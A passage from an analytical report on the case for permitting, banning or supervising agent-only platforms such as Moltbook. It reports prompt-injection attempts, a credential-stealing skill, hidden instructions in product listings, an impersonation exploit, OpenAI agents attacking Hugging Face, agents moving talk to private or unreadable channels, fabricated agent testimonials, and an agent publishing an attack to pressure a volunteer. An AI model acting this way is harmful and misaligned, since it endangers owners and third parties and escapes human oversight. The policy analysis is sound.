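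The clause may not bind every owner. EU law lets courts disregard standard terms that are seriously unfair to consumers. In most American states, someone under 18 can usually cancel a contract, so a 13-year-old owner may be able to avoid sole responsibility. An unclaimed agent may have no identifiable owner who accepted the terms.

The new terms are still an improvement for people outside the contract, because they make clear that agents are not responsible for their own actions and put owners on notice. An owner who has accepted responsibility in writing will find it harder to argue in court that she could not have foreseen trouble. But regulators and injured people outside the contract do not have to accept Meta's position that owners are "solely" responsible.

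### What authorities have done

The clearest official response came from the Dutch data protection authority on 12 February 2026, two weeks after Moltbook opened. It concerned OpenClaw and similar open-source agents. *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse* (2026), an article in the trade publication PPC Land, reports that the authority warned of data breaches, account takeovers and outsiders gaining remote control of computers. Aerdts later repeated the authority's advice not to use such agents on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data.

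This was advice to the public and did not order any company to change anything, although PPC Land calls it a formal warning. The concern was well founded, since Gizmodo reports that the security firm SecurityScorecard found at least 220,000 OpenClaw installations exposed by faulty settings. Following the advice would also limit leaks on Moltbook, although it wasn't about that site.

China has also focused on the software. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reported in March that Chinese regulators were looking for ways to protect people from OpenClaw's security risks. South Korea's general AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in that it requires disclosure, and requires human supervision only for high-impact uses. The supervision rules would probably not cover a forum for agents there either.

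No authority seems to have fined, sued or publicly investigated an agent-only platform by late November 2026. This is only weak evidence that the platforms comply with the law, because regulators often work for months before they announce a case. Moltbook has also shrunk since the spring, which makes it a less urgent target.

Regulators have used existing law to investigate companies whose AI posts in public. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a large-scale inquiry into X in February over Grok's images, and Ziady reports that it is examining whether X met its basic GDPR duties. The Commission did not need a new law about AI accounts or have to decide whether Grok was a user. That case was easier than Moltbook's would be, because one corporate group ran both X and Grok.

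The investigation most directly relevant to agent-only platforms concerns Muse. According to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026), Montana's attorney general is leading a multistate investigation into reports that Muse reads emails and texts without permission and exposes private details through shared chat links. The states have also demanded records on how Meta builds profiles of people who do not use Muse. Those people are in Daniel's position. Meta has 30 days to respond, and its answers will matter more once millions of Muse agents can share information with one another.

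## What is the case for letting these platforms operate?

Moltbook operates because no law forbids it, and almost nobody has made a full case for allowing it. Most arguments in its favour come from people with another purpose, such as researchers who wanted its data or journalists who were correcting a panic. Some of them also think Moltbook is dangerous.

### A place to study agents

Independent policy researcher Michelle De Mooy (2026) argues in *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* that Moltbook already causes measurable harm, but that people should treat it as a research environment under active study. De Mooy points out that AI systems mostly pick up habits from one another out of sight, such as when a company trains a model on text that another model wrote. On Moltbook, anyone can watch agents respond to one another, and researchers could check whether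 conventions from the site later appear in new models. This is a realistic concern, because Brach and colleagues have already trained models on Moltbook posts.

In a simulation, researchers choose the agents, their goals and the rules, so they may never see behaviour that their design leaves out. Moltbook's agents, by contrast, had thousands of owners with different aims. *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (Ma, 2026) quotes a post by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote that each agent had its own data, tools and instructions, and that a network of so many was unprecedented. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Moltbook the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*.

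The messiness of a live platform produced findings that a laboratory would probably have missed, because a simulated forum would have had no cryptocurrency spam unless somebody had thought to include it. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* compared two downloads of the site, from 9 and 16 February, and found that Moltbook had deleted 57,093 posts in between, most of them advertising cryptocurrency tokens. Discussion did not recover after the clean-up. Posts averaged 31.7 comments before the spam wave and 1.7 after it. The early average includes floods of automated comments, so the fall in real discussion was probably smaller.

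In another example, an account on Moltbook claimed to be Grok, X's chatbot, and passed the site's check because the real Grok account on X had confirmed it. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, reports that a person later admitted to arranging this with "an exploit". Alexander guesses that asking Grok on X to repeat the confirmation might have been enough. Moltbook's check relied on the assumption that a human runs each X account, and a simulation without a real X would not have exposed the mistake.

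Other findings came from observing many unfamiliar agents at once. *When Agents Talk* identified 74 classes of malicious activity, probably more than a single research team would have thought to simulate. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), a study of agents its researchers neither created nor controlled, found that Moltbook's communities were more alike than Reddit's. Over time, a community's identity also became less predictive of what its agents posted.

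The best reply is that much of what made Moltbook famous was already known. Platformer cites Smallville, a 2023 project by Stanford and Google researchers in which 25 agents played the residents of a small town and some social dynamics emerged. In a later project called Act I, bots tried to stage a revolution, backed out and tried to cover up the evidence. Researchers had also documented that copies of Claude tend to drift into discussing consciousness when they talk to one another.

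It is also hard for researchers to explain the behavior they observe on Moltbook. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* calls the site an "unprecedented testbed" and says its agents interact without human intervention. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, agree that it is a valuable testbed but find only limited evidence of autonomy, because outsiders cannot see the prompts behind the posts. Their view is more convincing, given how much owners and the operator shape what agents do. Ashery and colleagues could trace a group's bias to the way agents used their memories only because they controlled everything the agents saw. Moltbook is more useful for finding behavior that researchers can then explain through laboratory experiments.

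Researchers also need a varied population, and Moltbook's is less varied now that ten accounts write about half of its posts. The site listed more than 33,000 communities, but 80% of the recent posts sampled in Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) were in one called "general".

De Mooy thinks there is little time for study, because OpenAI will give its agents the lasting memory that she says Moltbook's agents lack. She is partly mistaken, since OpenClaw already has memory files, but her broader point holds, and it leads her to ask for new rules as well as study. A university would normally need an ethics board's approval to publish strangers' medical details as part of an experiment. Moltbook needed no such approval, so its value to research is a weak reason to leave it unchanged.

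### A forum that people can read

De Mooy also comes closest to arguing that these platforms should be allowed because people can observe them: "Rules that can't see a system can't govern it. We can see this one." If Moltbook closed, agents could still write to one another through business protocols and encrypted services that outsiders cannot read, so a forum that anyone can read seems better.

Readers of Moltbook have spotted problems there that they could not have spotted elsewhere. In January, an agent called Eudaemon_0 alarmed people by campaigning for encrypted messages between agents. Alexander discovered that the agent's owner had made its preferred messaging app, Claude Connect, so the campaign looked more like advertising than rebellion. According to another popular post, reproduced in the learning-community study, an agent scanned 286 skills and found one, disguised as a weather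 tool, that stole secret keys. Owners could read that warning as easily as their agents could.

But a public forum doesn't replace private channels, as Eudaemon_0 also shows. It used Moltbook to promote a private messenger, which helped move conversation out of public view. It also began to write constantly about *ikhlas*, an Islamic idea of sincerity. It got the idea from AI-Noon, an agent whose owner used it for prayer time reminders, and said it had learned more when the two talked privately. Alexander suspects that Claude Connect added messages from other agents to the receiver's permanent instructions. If he is right, the public could see that Eudaemon_0 had changed but not the exchange that changed it.

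A person who wants an agent to do something shady will prefer a private channel if one is available. Public posts are therefore a poor sample of what agents send one another, and finding nothing alarming in them would be little reassurance.

The claim that agents will talk anyway is stronger for some kinds of talk than others. Two companies that trade through agents need those agents to communicate. Much of the chatter on Moltbook exists because the site gives agents a checklist that includes taking part. If the site closed, many owners would probably not look for a secret replacement. Nobody has tested this, but Moltbook's decline since February suggests that many owners no longer care much about the site.

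Closing Moltbook would remove a public forum where people can read what AI agents write, while leaving open the channels people can't read. This is a good reason not to start with Moltbook, regardless of how hard a ban would be to enforce. The argument applies only while the forum stays public, and it doesn't support allowing an encrypted service such as Moltline.

### What agents and their owners get out of it

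Two days after Moltbook launched, Willison found "a ton of genuinely useful information" on it among the science fiction. In his main example, an agent explained how its owner had let it control an Android phone over the internet, and linked to a setup guide that Willison thought was really useful. Human readers like him can benefit from such posts whether or not agents learn anything from one another. In another early post, an agent described building a skill that turned a family doctor's medical newsletter into a podcast for the doctor's commute.

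Technical discussion has grown since then. According to Exame, the most upvoted posts in September discussed issues such as actions that stay queued after an agent loses permission to carry them out, and whether an owner's approval should expire. These are sensible concerns for anyone who runs an agent.

The learning-community paper, the largest study of this kind of exchange, classifies 231,080 posts from Moltbook's first three weeks by keyword. "Procedural" posts, meaning tutorials, build logs and similar advice, made up 14.8% of the total in the first eleven days and 18.3% by the third week. They also attracted the most comments at first, an average of 47.5 each.

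The paper provides less support for agents learning from one another than its title suggests:

- **Agents mostly made statements.** Posts with statements as titles outnumbered those with questions by about nine to one, although the questions drew more comments.
- **They rarely discussed the advice.** About 93% of comments responded to the original post, and only 7% to another comment, compared with 30 to 50% on Reddit. The researchers could retrieve only the first 100 comments on each post, which probably exaggerates the gap for busy threads.
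- **The categories are rough.** Words such as "built" or "how" could make a post procedural, and more than 40% of posts fitted no category.
- **A few posts distort the averages.** On the paper's figures, one warning about malicious skills received 112,796 comments, about half of all comments on security posts in the first eleven days.

The researchers say they could not measure whether agents learned anything. They also did not check whether any agent tried a piece of advice or whether it worked. The study provides decent evidence that agents post a lot of practical material, but almost none that other agents benefit from it.

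Agents' own testimonials don't fill this gap. Alexander proposes judging posts by whether they have real causes and real effects. One post seemed to pass because an agent thanked another for a workflow that had improved its work. But the agent giving thanks also claimed that it used to spend weeks debating the right architecture, which Alexander thinks no AI of the time could have done. He concluded that the agent had made it up. An owner quoted in *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) similarly found that his agent had posted about a conversation they never had.

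Lee and colleagues suggest that societies of agents might also make AI more creative, since agents with different goals could refine one another's ideas. This is speculation, and Moltbook offers little support for it so far. Alexander found that the agents' building projects mostly copied human websites and all seemed to involve some human help. Lai and colleagues found that long-running agents tend to repeat themselves.

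The larger promised benefit is that agents will buy and book things for their owners. UNN reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, believes billions of Muse agents could do more for people and businesses by working together than separately. There is clearly some demand. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had started using Muse within weeks of its September launch, and that they spend an average of about $200 per purchase. Meta plans to charge businesses fees on such transactions, so Zuckerberg has a financial interest in promoting them.

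These purchases show that people want an agent to shop for them, but not that agents need a forum of their own. Platformer makes a similar unsupported inference when it lists a car purchase among the achievements of Moltbook's agents. That purchase seems to be one Willison describes, in which an OpenClaw agent negotiated by email with several human-run dealerships, something it could have done without Moltbook.

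Lee and colleagues offer a better argument for platforms built for agents. Today's shopping sites were designed for people, and a seller can trick an agent into buying by hiding an instruction in a product description. A platform designed for agents could screen for such instructions.

Buyers could still lose out. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents competing in a simulated market divided it among themselves without being told to. A network of shopping agents also needs access to payment details, and Amazon has blocked Muse from buying on its site over concerns about how Muse handles customers' credentials. The usefulness argument is therefore strongest for services that don't yet exist, and safeguards would be a large part of what makes them useful. Such services would also resemble A2A more than an open forum.

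### Alarm about the wrong things

In early February, headlines described agents plotting against humanity. Brown, an editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, replied on 2 February that the viral posts had not held up to scrutiny. She relied on Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Stewart had no obvious interest in playing down the threat. He found that one of the posts proposing private communication may never have existed, and he traced two others to people marketing messaging apps for AI.

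Brown makes another point that holds no matter who wrote the posts. Language models learned from Reddit and science fiction, so AI agents on a site that looks like Reddit will produce posts that read like both. She quotes the journalist Max Read, who compared Moltbook to a science fiction story that writes itself. On this view, an agent's call for a secret language continues a familiar plot and is not evidence of a plan.

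This kind of alarm has a precedent. In 2017, Facebook researchers trained chatbots to bargain with each other, and newspapers reported the bots' garbled English as a secret language. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) relays the comparison to Moltbook but adds that the platform may be risky for different reasons.

Brown is persuasive about the posts, and later research into how people staged or prompted them mostly supports her. But an agent that is only imitating can still do damage. Alexander imagines a man playing a barbarian at a Renaissance fair who stays in character so faithfully that he robs the local bank. An agent that plays a thief and has its owner's passwords is similar. Brown partly concedes this when she writes that agents could prompt one another to use their connected tools. She never says whether the law should permit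 Moltbook, so it would be wrong to cite her as arguing that it should.

Kate Klonick's *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026) best states the claim that the real failures have ordinary remedies, although it discusses the July attack on Hugging Face and never mentions Moltbook. Klonick, a law professor, argues that OpenAI described its own mistake as a sign of how powerful its models were. In her account, the company had lowered the models' safeguards for a test and failed to contain the models properly.

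Klonick worries that awe at the technology will lead lawmakers to choose the wrong remedy. The day after OpenAI's announcement, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. She prefers independent audits, security standards for internal testing and liability for harm to outsiders. She also wants mandatory incident reports, which the bill includes.

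Her advice to look for the actual failure before choosing a remedy applies well to Moltbook's January breach. An outside security check before launch would probably have caught the faulty database setting, while a rule aimed at rebellious agents would not have protected the people whose email addresses were exposed. Moltbook also had the kind of hype she describes, since frightening posts drew attention to the site and to the messaging apps that some of the posters were selling.

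The rest applies less well to Moltbook. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it was obvious which company should improve its security and who might have to pay. Moltbook's agents have many owners, some of whom nobody can trace. Klonick also compares OpenAI's failure to a door that somebody left open, but Moltbook is open on purpose, because agents go there to read what strangers have written. Platformer saw this as a new kind of harm, and claimed that no mainstream social network had given bad actors an open channel for spreading malware to its users' devices. This is overstated, since people have long shared malicious links on ordinary networks, but a person has to click a link, while an agent may follow an instruction as soon as it reads it.

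There is no complete fix for that weakness yet. In January, Willison named one promising design from Google DeepMind but had not seen a convincing implementation of it. De Mooy argues that harm can also come from the way a platform makes agents interact, even when no single agent seems to break a rule. Klonick's article also predates METR's report on the agents' message board. Better containment might still have prevented the attack, but the agents' communication was part of the problem, and an audit of containment alone would have missed that.

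### With conditions or without?

Together, these arguments support permission with conditions. A forum is worth keeping for its visibility only if it stays public, and moving more of its traffic into private messages would weaken that case. It is useful for research only if outsiders can read the posts, though researchers could study most of what interests them with personal details removed. If the real failures have ordinary remedies, somebody has to apply them, and in January Moltbook's operator had not. Klonick herself wants binding duties for AI companies, so her article does not support letting platforms operate unregulated.

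Supporters of permission without new conditions could say that evidence of serious harm is thin, that data protection and consumer law already cover the worst conduct, and that owners and readers may have free speech rights. They could add that Moltbook is now small and that special rules for it might mostly burden hobbyists. This is a reasonable argument against elaborate new rules, but it relies on authorities enforcing laws they have not yet applied to any agent-only platform.

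The case also varies with the kind of platform. Researchers can study Moltbook and the public can read it, but there is little proof that it is useful. A business network of purchasing agents could save its customers time and money, though outsiders would see almost nothing of what happens on it. The case is weakest for an encrypted service for anonymous agents, since the public can't study or read its traffic and nobody has yet shown that it does much good.

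## What is the case for prohibiting them, and what would a ban cover?

A service that does nobody much good is not, for that reason alone, one that the law should forbid. People who want to prohibit agent-only platforms have to show that the platforms do harm that nothing milder would prevent. Moltbook's critics rarely set this argument out in full, but the best version seems to be:

1. Agent-only platforms harm people who never agreed to take part.
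2. Nobody has to answer for the harm.
3. Measures short of a ban cannot cure this.
4. Therefore the platforms should not run.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a ban would work. If agents kept talking elsewhere, people outside the platforms would be no safer.

### Does the harm fall on people who never agreed to it?

Some of the harm could fall on people who never joined such a platform. In the invented example, Daniel never joined anything, but his sister's agent posts about his chemotherapy. In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, the AI critic Gary Marcus advises people not to use a friend's computer if the friend has installed OpenClaw, because any password they type there might be vulnerable. The blog post *Tech Things* describes an OpenClaw agent that looked into the public record of a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular program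 for drawing charts, and wrote an article attacking the volunteer to put pressure on them.

But an agent can use any blog to publish an attack, and the friend's computer is unsafe whether or not its agent visits Moltbook. These risks are good reasons to worry about OpenClaw, but they provide less support for closing a forum.

Many of the documented losses on Moltbook itself, such as exposed API keys, affected owners who chose to connect an agent. Many of them probably didn't understand the risk, but clear warnings and consumer law can address that. A writer for the technology site nextpit describes a harm that affects everyone, the environmental impact of running AI so that bots can "spew hatred" and promote cryptocurrency to each other. The same complaint applies to any frivolous use of AI, and without a measurement of Moltbook's share of the impact, it isn't an argument against Moltbook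 in particular.

So this premise is true of some harms, and disclosures about third persons are the clearest case. Nobody has counted how often those happen.

### Does nobody have to answer for it?

In an NBC interview, Schlicht said of Clawd Clawderberg, the agent that moderated Moltbook, "I have no idea what he's doing." Critics can cite that remark, but an operator is still responsible for legal duties it hands to a program, and Moltbook now belongs to one of the richest companies in the world.

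Friedman (2026), in *The Moltbook Moment*, argues that new laws all treat AI as a tool with a human in the loop. His examples are California's laws on companion chatbots and training data, and a Texas law that he describes as mostly about government use of AI. He is right that these laws weren't written for networks of agents. But he wrongly claims that 37,000 agents built Moltbook without human intervention, which makes the legal gap look wider than it is. Data protection and consumer law apply to whoever set up the agent or the site, even if nobody is watching it.

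A weaker version of the premise holds, because sometimes nobody can be held responsible for what an agent posts. If an agent invents an accusation that its owner never saw, nobody may be at fault under American defamation law. Some owners also can't be traced. But anonymous people post lies on ordinary forums too, and the law doesn't usually require a forum to close for that.

A legislature could fill much of this gap by making owners liable for what their agents publish, and the operator liable where it cannot identify an owner. To help trace owners, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, has published a proposal that every autonomous agent should produce a cryptographic token on demand. The token would mark the agent as artificial and, if the agent can learn, include a record of its ownership. A ban is unnecessary if measures like these would work, so the case for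 one rests mainly on the claim that they wouldn't.

### Can anything milder cure the problem?

An operator can fix ordinary security failures, as Moltbook did after the Wiz report. It can also change how agents behave by rewriting their checklist.

Prompt injection is harder to prevent. In a version of his essay for UnHerd, Marcus (2026) cites researcher Michael Riegler's finding that 2.6% of Moltbook's content consisted of injection attempts. In one, an agent posted a cheerful greeting and used hidden code to ask other agents to upvote it. That request was fairly harmless, but a person reading the page would have seen only the greeting. Software can search for hidden text, but it cannot reliably catch a harmful request written in an ordinary sentence.

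The claim is strongest for personal data that has already spread, because nobody can remove Daniel's diagnosis from strangers' memory files. A remedy would have to work before the data spreads. If only agents without access to private files could join Moltbook, Ruth's agent would have had nothing to reveal. But Moltbook cannot check what is on Ruth's computer, so it would have to rely on her to report her agent's access accurately. The rule would prevent many leaks by careful owners but few by careless ones.

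That is well short of a complete fix, but a ban would not be one either, since Ruth's agent could still email the diagnosis to the wrong person. A fair comparison would weigh the harm that would remain under good rules against the harm that would remain under a ban, along with the drawbacks of each. Supporters of a ban have not made that comparison, and it would be difficult because no authority has yet imposed any special rules on an agent-only platform.

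Another reason to doubt milder measures, Friedman suggests, is that they arrive too late. Researchers documented attacks on Moltbook within 72 hours of its launch. The American standards agency NIST was then still collecting comments on the security of AI agents, and Friedman expected its recommendations in late 2026 or 2027. The complaint is fair, but passing a law to ban the platforms would also be slow.

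A temporary order under existing law is much faster. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. A European authority that found Moltbook's database open could have tried a similar order, if it could show that the GDPR applied to the site.

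### Who has actually called for a ban?

Press coverage tends to treat three different recommendations as the same: that people not connect an agent, that a platform close until it is secure, and that the law prohibit such platforms.

The famous warnings all give advice rather than call for a ban. Marcus calls Moltbook "an accident waiting to happen", but what he recommends is avoiding the software: "don't use OpenClaw. Period." In the UnHerd version, he adds that he doesn't expect agents to go away and sees reason to research them.

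Karpathy was at first one of Moltbook's best-known admirers, but he later called it a "dumpster fire" and said he did not recommend running such agents on one's own computer. He had tried the system only in an isolated environment, and said that "even then I was scared". Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, quotes both men accurately, but someone who read only the headline might think they wanted the site shut down. Goldman (2026), also in Fortune, quotes the researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer, who thinks ordinary users might want to avoid OpenClaw while hobbyists' experiments teach everyone else about its security problems. For that to happen, the experiments more or less have to continue.

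No well-known researcher, regulator or legislator seems to have called for a suspension or a legal ban. The clearest demand comes from a private individual, Micah Thompson, who started a petition five days after Moltbook opened. In *Shut down Moltbook to prevent AI-related threats*, Thompson (2026) asks in one place for the site's closure "in its current form" and an outside review of its data and moderation, which sounds like a suspension. Elsewhere he wants authorities to shut down sites like Moltbook "for good". He is concerned about both vulnerable readers and human extinction. He quotes several cruel messages that he attributes to Moltbook's bots, but links to none of them. He also believes that people cannot change what happens inside the site, though in fact the bots' owners and the site's operator can.

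Organisations that want prohibitions have other targets. PauseAI's *Is the birth of Moltbook a seminal moment* treats Moltbook as a warning and asks governments to pause the development of superhuman AI, but not to close Moltbook. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Forkast reported did not yet have a bill number. A ban on building superintelligence would probably not cover Moltbook, because a forum for today's agents is not a superintelligence.

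The argument isn't wrong just because it lacks prominent supporters, but without them nobody has drafted a ban in detail, and doing so is difficult.

### What would the law prohibit?

Suppose a legislature tried this wording: *no one may operate an online service through which AI agents send messages to one another without a person approving each message.*

This ban would stop Moltbook, but it would also stop a company from using one agent to write software and another to check it, unless an employee approved every exchange between them. The company owns both agents, can keep their logs and is plainly responsible for the result, so the problem the ban is supposed to solve doesn't arise. A university simulation would be illegal too, even if the agents and their secrets were all invented. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues could not have used their private replica of Moltbook to learn how false claims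 enter an agent's memory.

A better draft would add that the service must be *open to agents belonging to unrelated owners*. The table compares the two.

| Case | First draft | Draft limited to open services |
|---|---|---|
| Public agent forum | Covers it | Covers it |
| Encrypted messenger for agents | Covers it if somebody operates it | Covers it if somebody operates it |
| A company's internal team of agents | Covers it wrongly | Leaves it alone |
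| Agents of two firms negotiating a contract | Probably covers it, wrongly | Leaves it alone, unless they meet on an open marketplace |
| University simulation | Covers it wrongly | Leaves it alone |

The limited draft would still be hard to apply to the messenger, Moltline. Its messages appear to travel over a general messaging network, so it isn't obvious who "operates" the service. If the network counts as the operator, the ban might hit a system that people also use to write to each other, but if nobody does, the ban misses the kind of platform with the weakest case for existing.

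The ban would also cover some harmless services. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* lists gaming sites among the services for agents that existed by February 2026. A site where strangers' agents play against each other would break the law if the moves counted as messages. An open marketplace where shopping agents compare offers would also break it, though such a marketplace may be the most useful thing anyone builds in this field.

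It also would not cover the worst incident so far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all belonged to OpenAI, so their message board was not open to unrelated owners. The first draft might have covered the board, but only by also covering every company's internal agents.

Lawmakers might try to spare ordinary websites by banning only services where agents alone may post, but Moltbook could then avoid the ban by officially allowing people to post. It might not need to make that change, because evidence that people have been posting there all along would help its defence.

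Another option is to define the ban by outcome, for example by prohibiting any agent platform that endangers the public. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues against this approach for artificial general intelligence, because a rule that applies only after the harm has happened comes too late. It argues that the law should name measurable features that lead to the harm, as nuclear agreements do with amounts such as 8 kg of plutonium. It also warns that companies will look for ways around whatever feature the law names.

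That advice is only partly relevant to Moltbook. The post is mainly about extinction, after which no court could correct anything. If a court wrongly lets a leaky forum stay open today, it can close it next month, so some vagueness is tolerable here. The advice to name the dangerous feature is still useful. On Moltbook, that feature is probably that agents with access to private files and passwords read text from strangers. A rule about that would cover the real risk on Moltbook, but it would also cover an agent that reads its owner's email, since strangers send email too. It would then be a rule about agents in general rather than platforms.

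### Could a state enforce it?

A ban would be quite easy to enforce against a large domestic company. Anthropic shut off access to two newly released models in June, after the Trump administration placed export controls on them (Masnick, 2026). Meta would presumably close Moltbook just as promptly if a valid law required it, even if it later challenged the law in court.

A ban would be harder to enforce against small operators. Schlicht had an AI assistant write Moltbook's code, so a hobbyist could build a replacement quickly and run it from a computer at home. The *HEARTBEAT* paper mentions a directory, Moltiverse, that already listed more than 50 active services for agents, in 12 categories, in February. An authority could pursue the biggest ones, but it would have to find out who ran each of them, and some would reopen under other names.

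Operators abroad could ignore the order. A government could make internet providers block their sites, but an owner could get around the block just by running their OpenClaw agent on a server rented in another country.

Banning the software would not help much either. OpenClaw is open source, many computers already have copies, and most of what people do with it has nothing to do with Moltbook. In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told Gardels that open-source AI spreads throughout the world immediately, including to China, Russia and Iran. He was talking about models, but the point applies at least as well to a program as small as a forum.

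That leaves the companies whose models the agents use. Anthropic or OpenAI could refuse requests containing the checklist of a banned platform, which would cut off many agents at once. But they would have to scan their customers' private traffic for banned websites, and owners could avoid the scan by running an open model on their own machines.

A ban would still do some good. Most people obey the law, and an owner who installed the Moltbook skill on a whim would not rent a foreign server to keep it. With far fewer agents taking part, an attacker's post would reach fewer machines. But people who use agents for fraud or aggressive marketing have a reason to move to foreign servers, and casual owners mostly don't, so a ban would probably reduce the traffic while making a larger share of it harmful.

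It is less certain that the remaining agents would go where people cannot read them. Moving an agent can be as simple as giving it a different skill file, and several of Moltbook's imitators are public forums. Some agents would move to a readable site in another country, where researchers could still study them but the country that imposed the ban could not make the operator remove anything. Owners with something to hide can already use encryption, so a ban would make agents harder to observe mainly by removing Moltbook as the convenient public option.

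### A narrower ban on channels that nobody can read

A government worried about losing sight of what agents tell each other could ban only unreadable channels and leave public forums alone. Schmidt comes close to this idea in his interview with Gardels, though he doesn't propose a law. He expects agents to work together eventually, and says some people think they will develop their own language. Agents that communicate and act in ways people don't understand are "the limit, in my view", he says, and he raises the possibility of unplugging the computer.

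Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has a similar view about the design of models. According to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), he thinks people must be able to control AI in language they understand, even if this means giving up some capability. That promise is about Microsoft's own systems, and competitors may not want to give up capability too.

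"Unreadable" can mean a message is encrypted, so people without the key see nonsense, or that it is in a form no person can interpret even with the key. A ban would work very differently in each case.

Messages that no person can interpret are mostly a future problem. AI researchers use the word "neuralese" for reasoning that a model carries forward as lists of numbers and never turns into words. *What is neuralese?* explains that no publicly available model is known to use it and that its supposed benefits are unproven. A ban on such messages would disrupt little now, and it is easier to forbid a practice before businesses depend on it. Agents routinely send each other images and compressed files that look like gibberish until a standard program opens them, so a sensible rule would cover only messages that no available tool can turn into something a person understands. Much of the burden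 would fall on model developers, since a forum cannot control how a model represents its thoughts.

Encrypted messages are the more immediate problem, and the effect of a ban depends on who must be able to read them. If only the owner must, Moltline may already comply, because the owner can hold the key to her agent's messages. The ban would then change very little. If the operator or the police must be able to read them too, the ban would prohibit end-to-end encryption for agents.

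The main objection to that stricter version is privacy, because it could easily expose the people it is meant to protect. Suppose Ruth's agent sends Daniel's agent a private message about who will collect the children on Thursday while Daniel is at the hospital. Encryption would keep the message private, but if the operator must keep a readable copy, a record of his hospital visit sits in another company's database. A security mistake could then expose it, as happened with private messages on Moltbook.

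Companies would object because the record could expose trade secrets. A purchasing agent may be given the highest price its firm would pay, and the firm's negotiation notes could be very valuable to a rival. The firm would have to trust every operator and official with access to the record, and a court could not make a leaked price secret again.

Both objections are about outsiders, so a milder rule could largely meet them. Each owner would keep a readable record of what her agent sent and received, and an investigator would need a court order to see it. Companies already hand over employees' emails on similar terms. The records would still attract thieves, and an owner acting in bad faith could delete hers, though a missing record might count against her. This rule would not require a ban on encryption, and a forum like Moltbook could keep running under it.

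## Can people in practice supervise what agents say to one another?

A readable record of agents' messages is useful only if somebody reads it, and agents can write much faster than people can read. A law requiring operators or owners to supervise the messages would achieve little if nobody could comply with it.

### How much is there to read?

*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* reports that Moltbook claimed more than 12 million comments about three weeks after its launch. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take about 33,300 hours. Finishing in three weeks would require about 280 people reading 40 hours a week.

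A person can only skim a comment in ten seconds. Comments averaged 289 characters (around 50 words) at first and 518 by the third week. The calculation also leaves out posts, private messages and peaks in activity. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded 2.2 million comments on the busiest day in early February. At ten seconds each, reading them would take about 760 people an eight-hour shift.

Moltbook is much quieter now, with about 10,000 posts a day. It also gets roughly 30,000 comments a day, judging by the change between its own total from March and De Marzo and colleagues' count from October. At thirty seconds per post and ten per comment, about 30 full-time staff could read everything. The estimate is rough because the two counts use different methods, but Meta could clearly afford a team of that size.

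An operator doesn't have to read everything. The table shows how many readers it would have needed for the 12 million comments in three weeks, still at ten seconds per comment. The middle rows use the shares of 2.5 million posts and comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues' software assigned to each category.

| What people read | Comments | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12 million | 280 |
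| Anything flagged as toxic, manipulative or malicious (27.6%) | 3.3 million | 77 |
| Only what the software flags as malicious (7.2%) | 860,000 | 20 |
| A random 1% | 120,000 | 3 |

Flagging saves less work than the table suggests, because a reader may need to look at the whole thread to judge a flagged comment. If each flagged comment takes a minute to judge, the work needs 120 readers instead of 20. This estimate also depends heavily on the software, since *When Agents Talk* classed only 1.48% of posts as malicious. Readers also never see the harmful comments that the software misses.

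Random sampling can show how common a problem is, but it misses most individual cases. One person could read a random sample of 10,000 comments in 28 hours. If 1.5% of all comments were malicious, that sample would usually estimate the share to within a quarter of a percentage point. But the reader would have seen only one comment in 1,200, so nearly all the malicious ones would still be online.

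Starting with the worst accounts would be more efficient, because ten of the 30,528 authors produced about a fifth of the content that Zerhoudi and colleagues' software flagged as harmful.

Posting limits reduce the amount people have to read, but perhaps by less than one would expect. On 31 January, Moltbook limited agents to 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart. At the peak, 33,790 agents were active in one day. If each had used its full allowance, they would have written almost 3.4 million comments, more than the site's actual daily record. Such a limit can stop one account from flooding the site, but people still can't read everything unless the limit is very low or the operator also limits the number of accounts.

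### What did Moltbook's controls achieve?

Moltbook evidently didn't enforce its comment limit on everyone. Five days after the limit took effect, four accounts posted more than 118,000 comments in a day, nearly 30,000 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no effect of the limit on the site's overall activity.

The cap on new agents, introduced on 8 February, can't by itself explain how far their activity fell. A new agent's first-day actions other than posting dropped from an average of about 29 to fewer than one, but the cap still allowed 20 comments. It's more likely that many accounts created that week existed only to post cryptocurrency spam and never commented.

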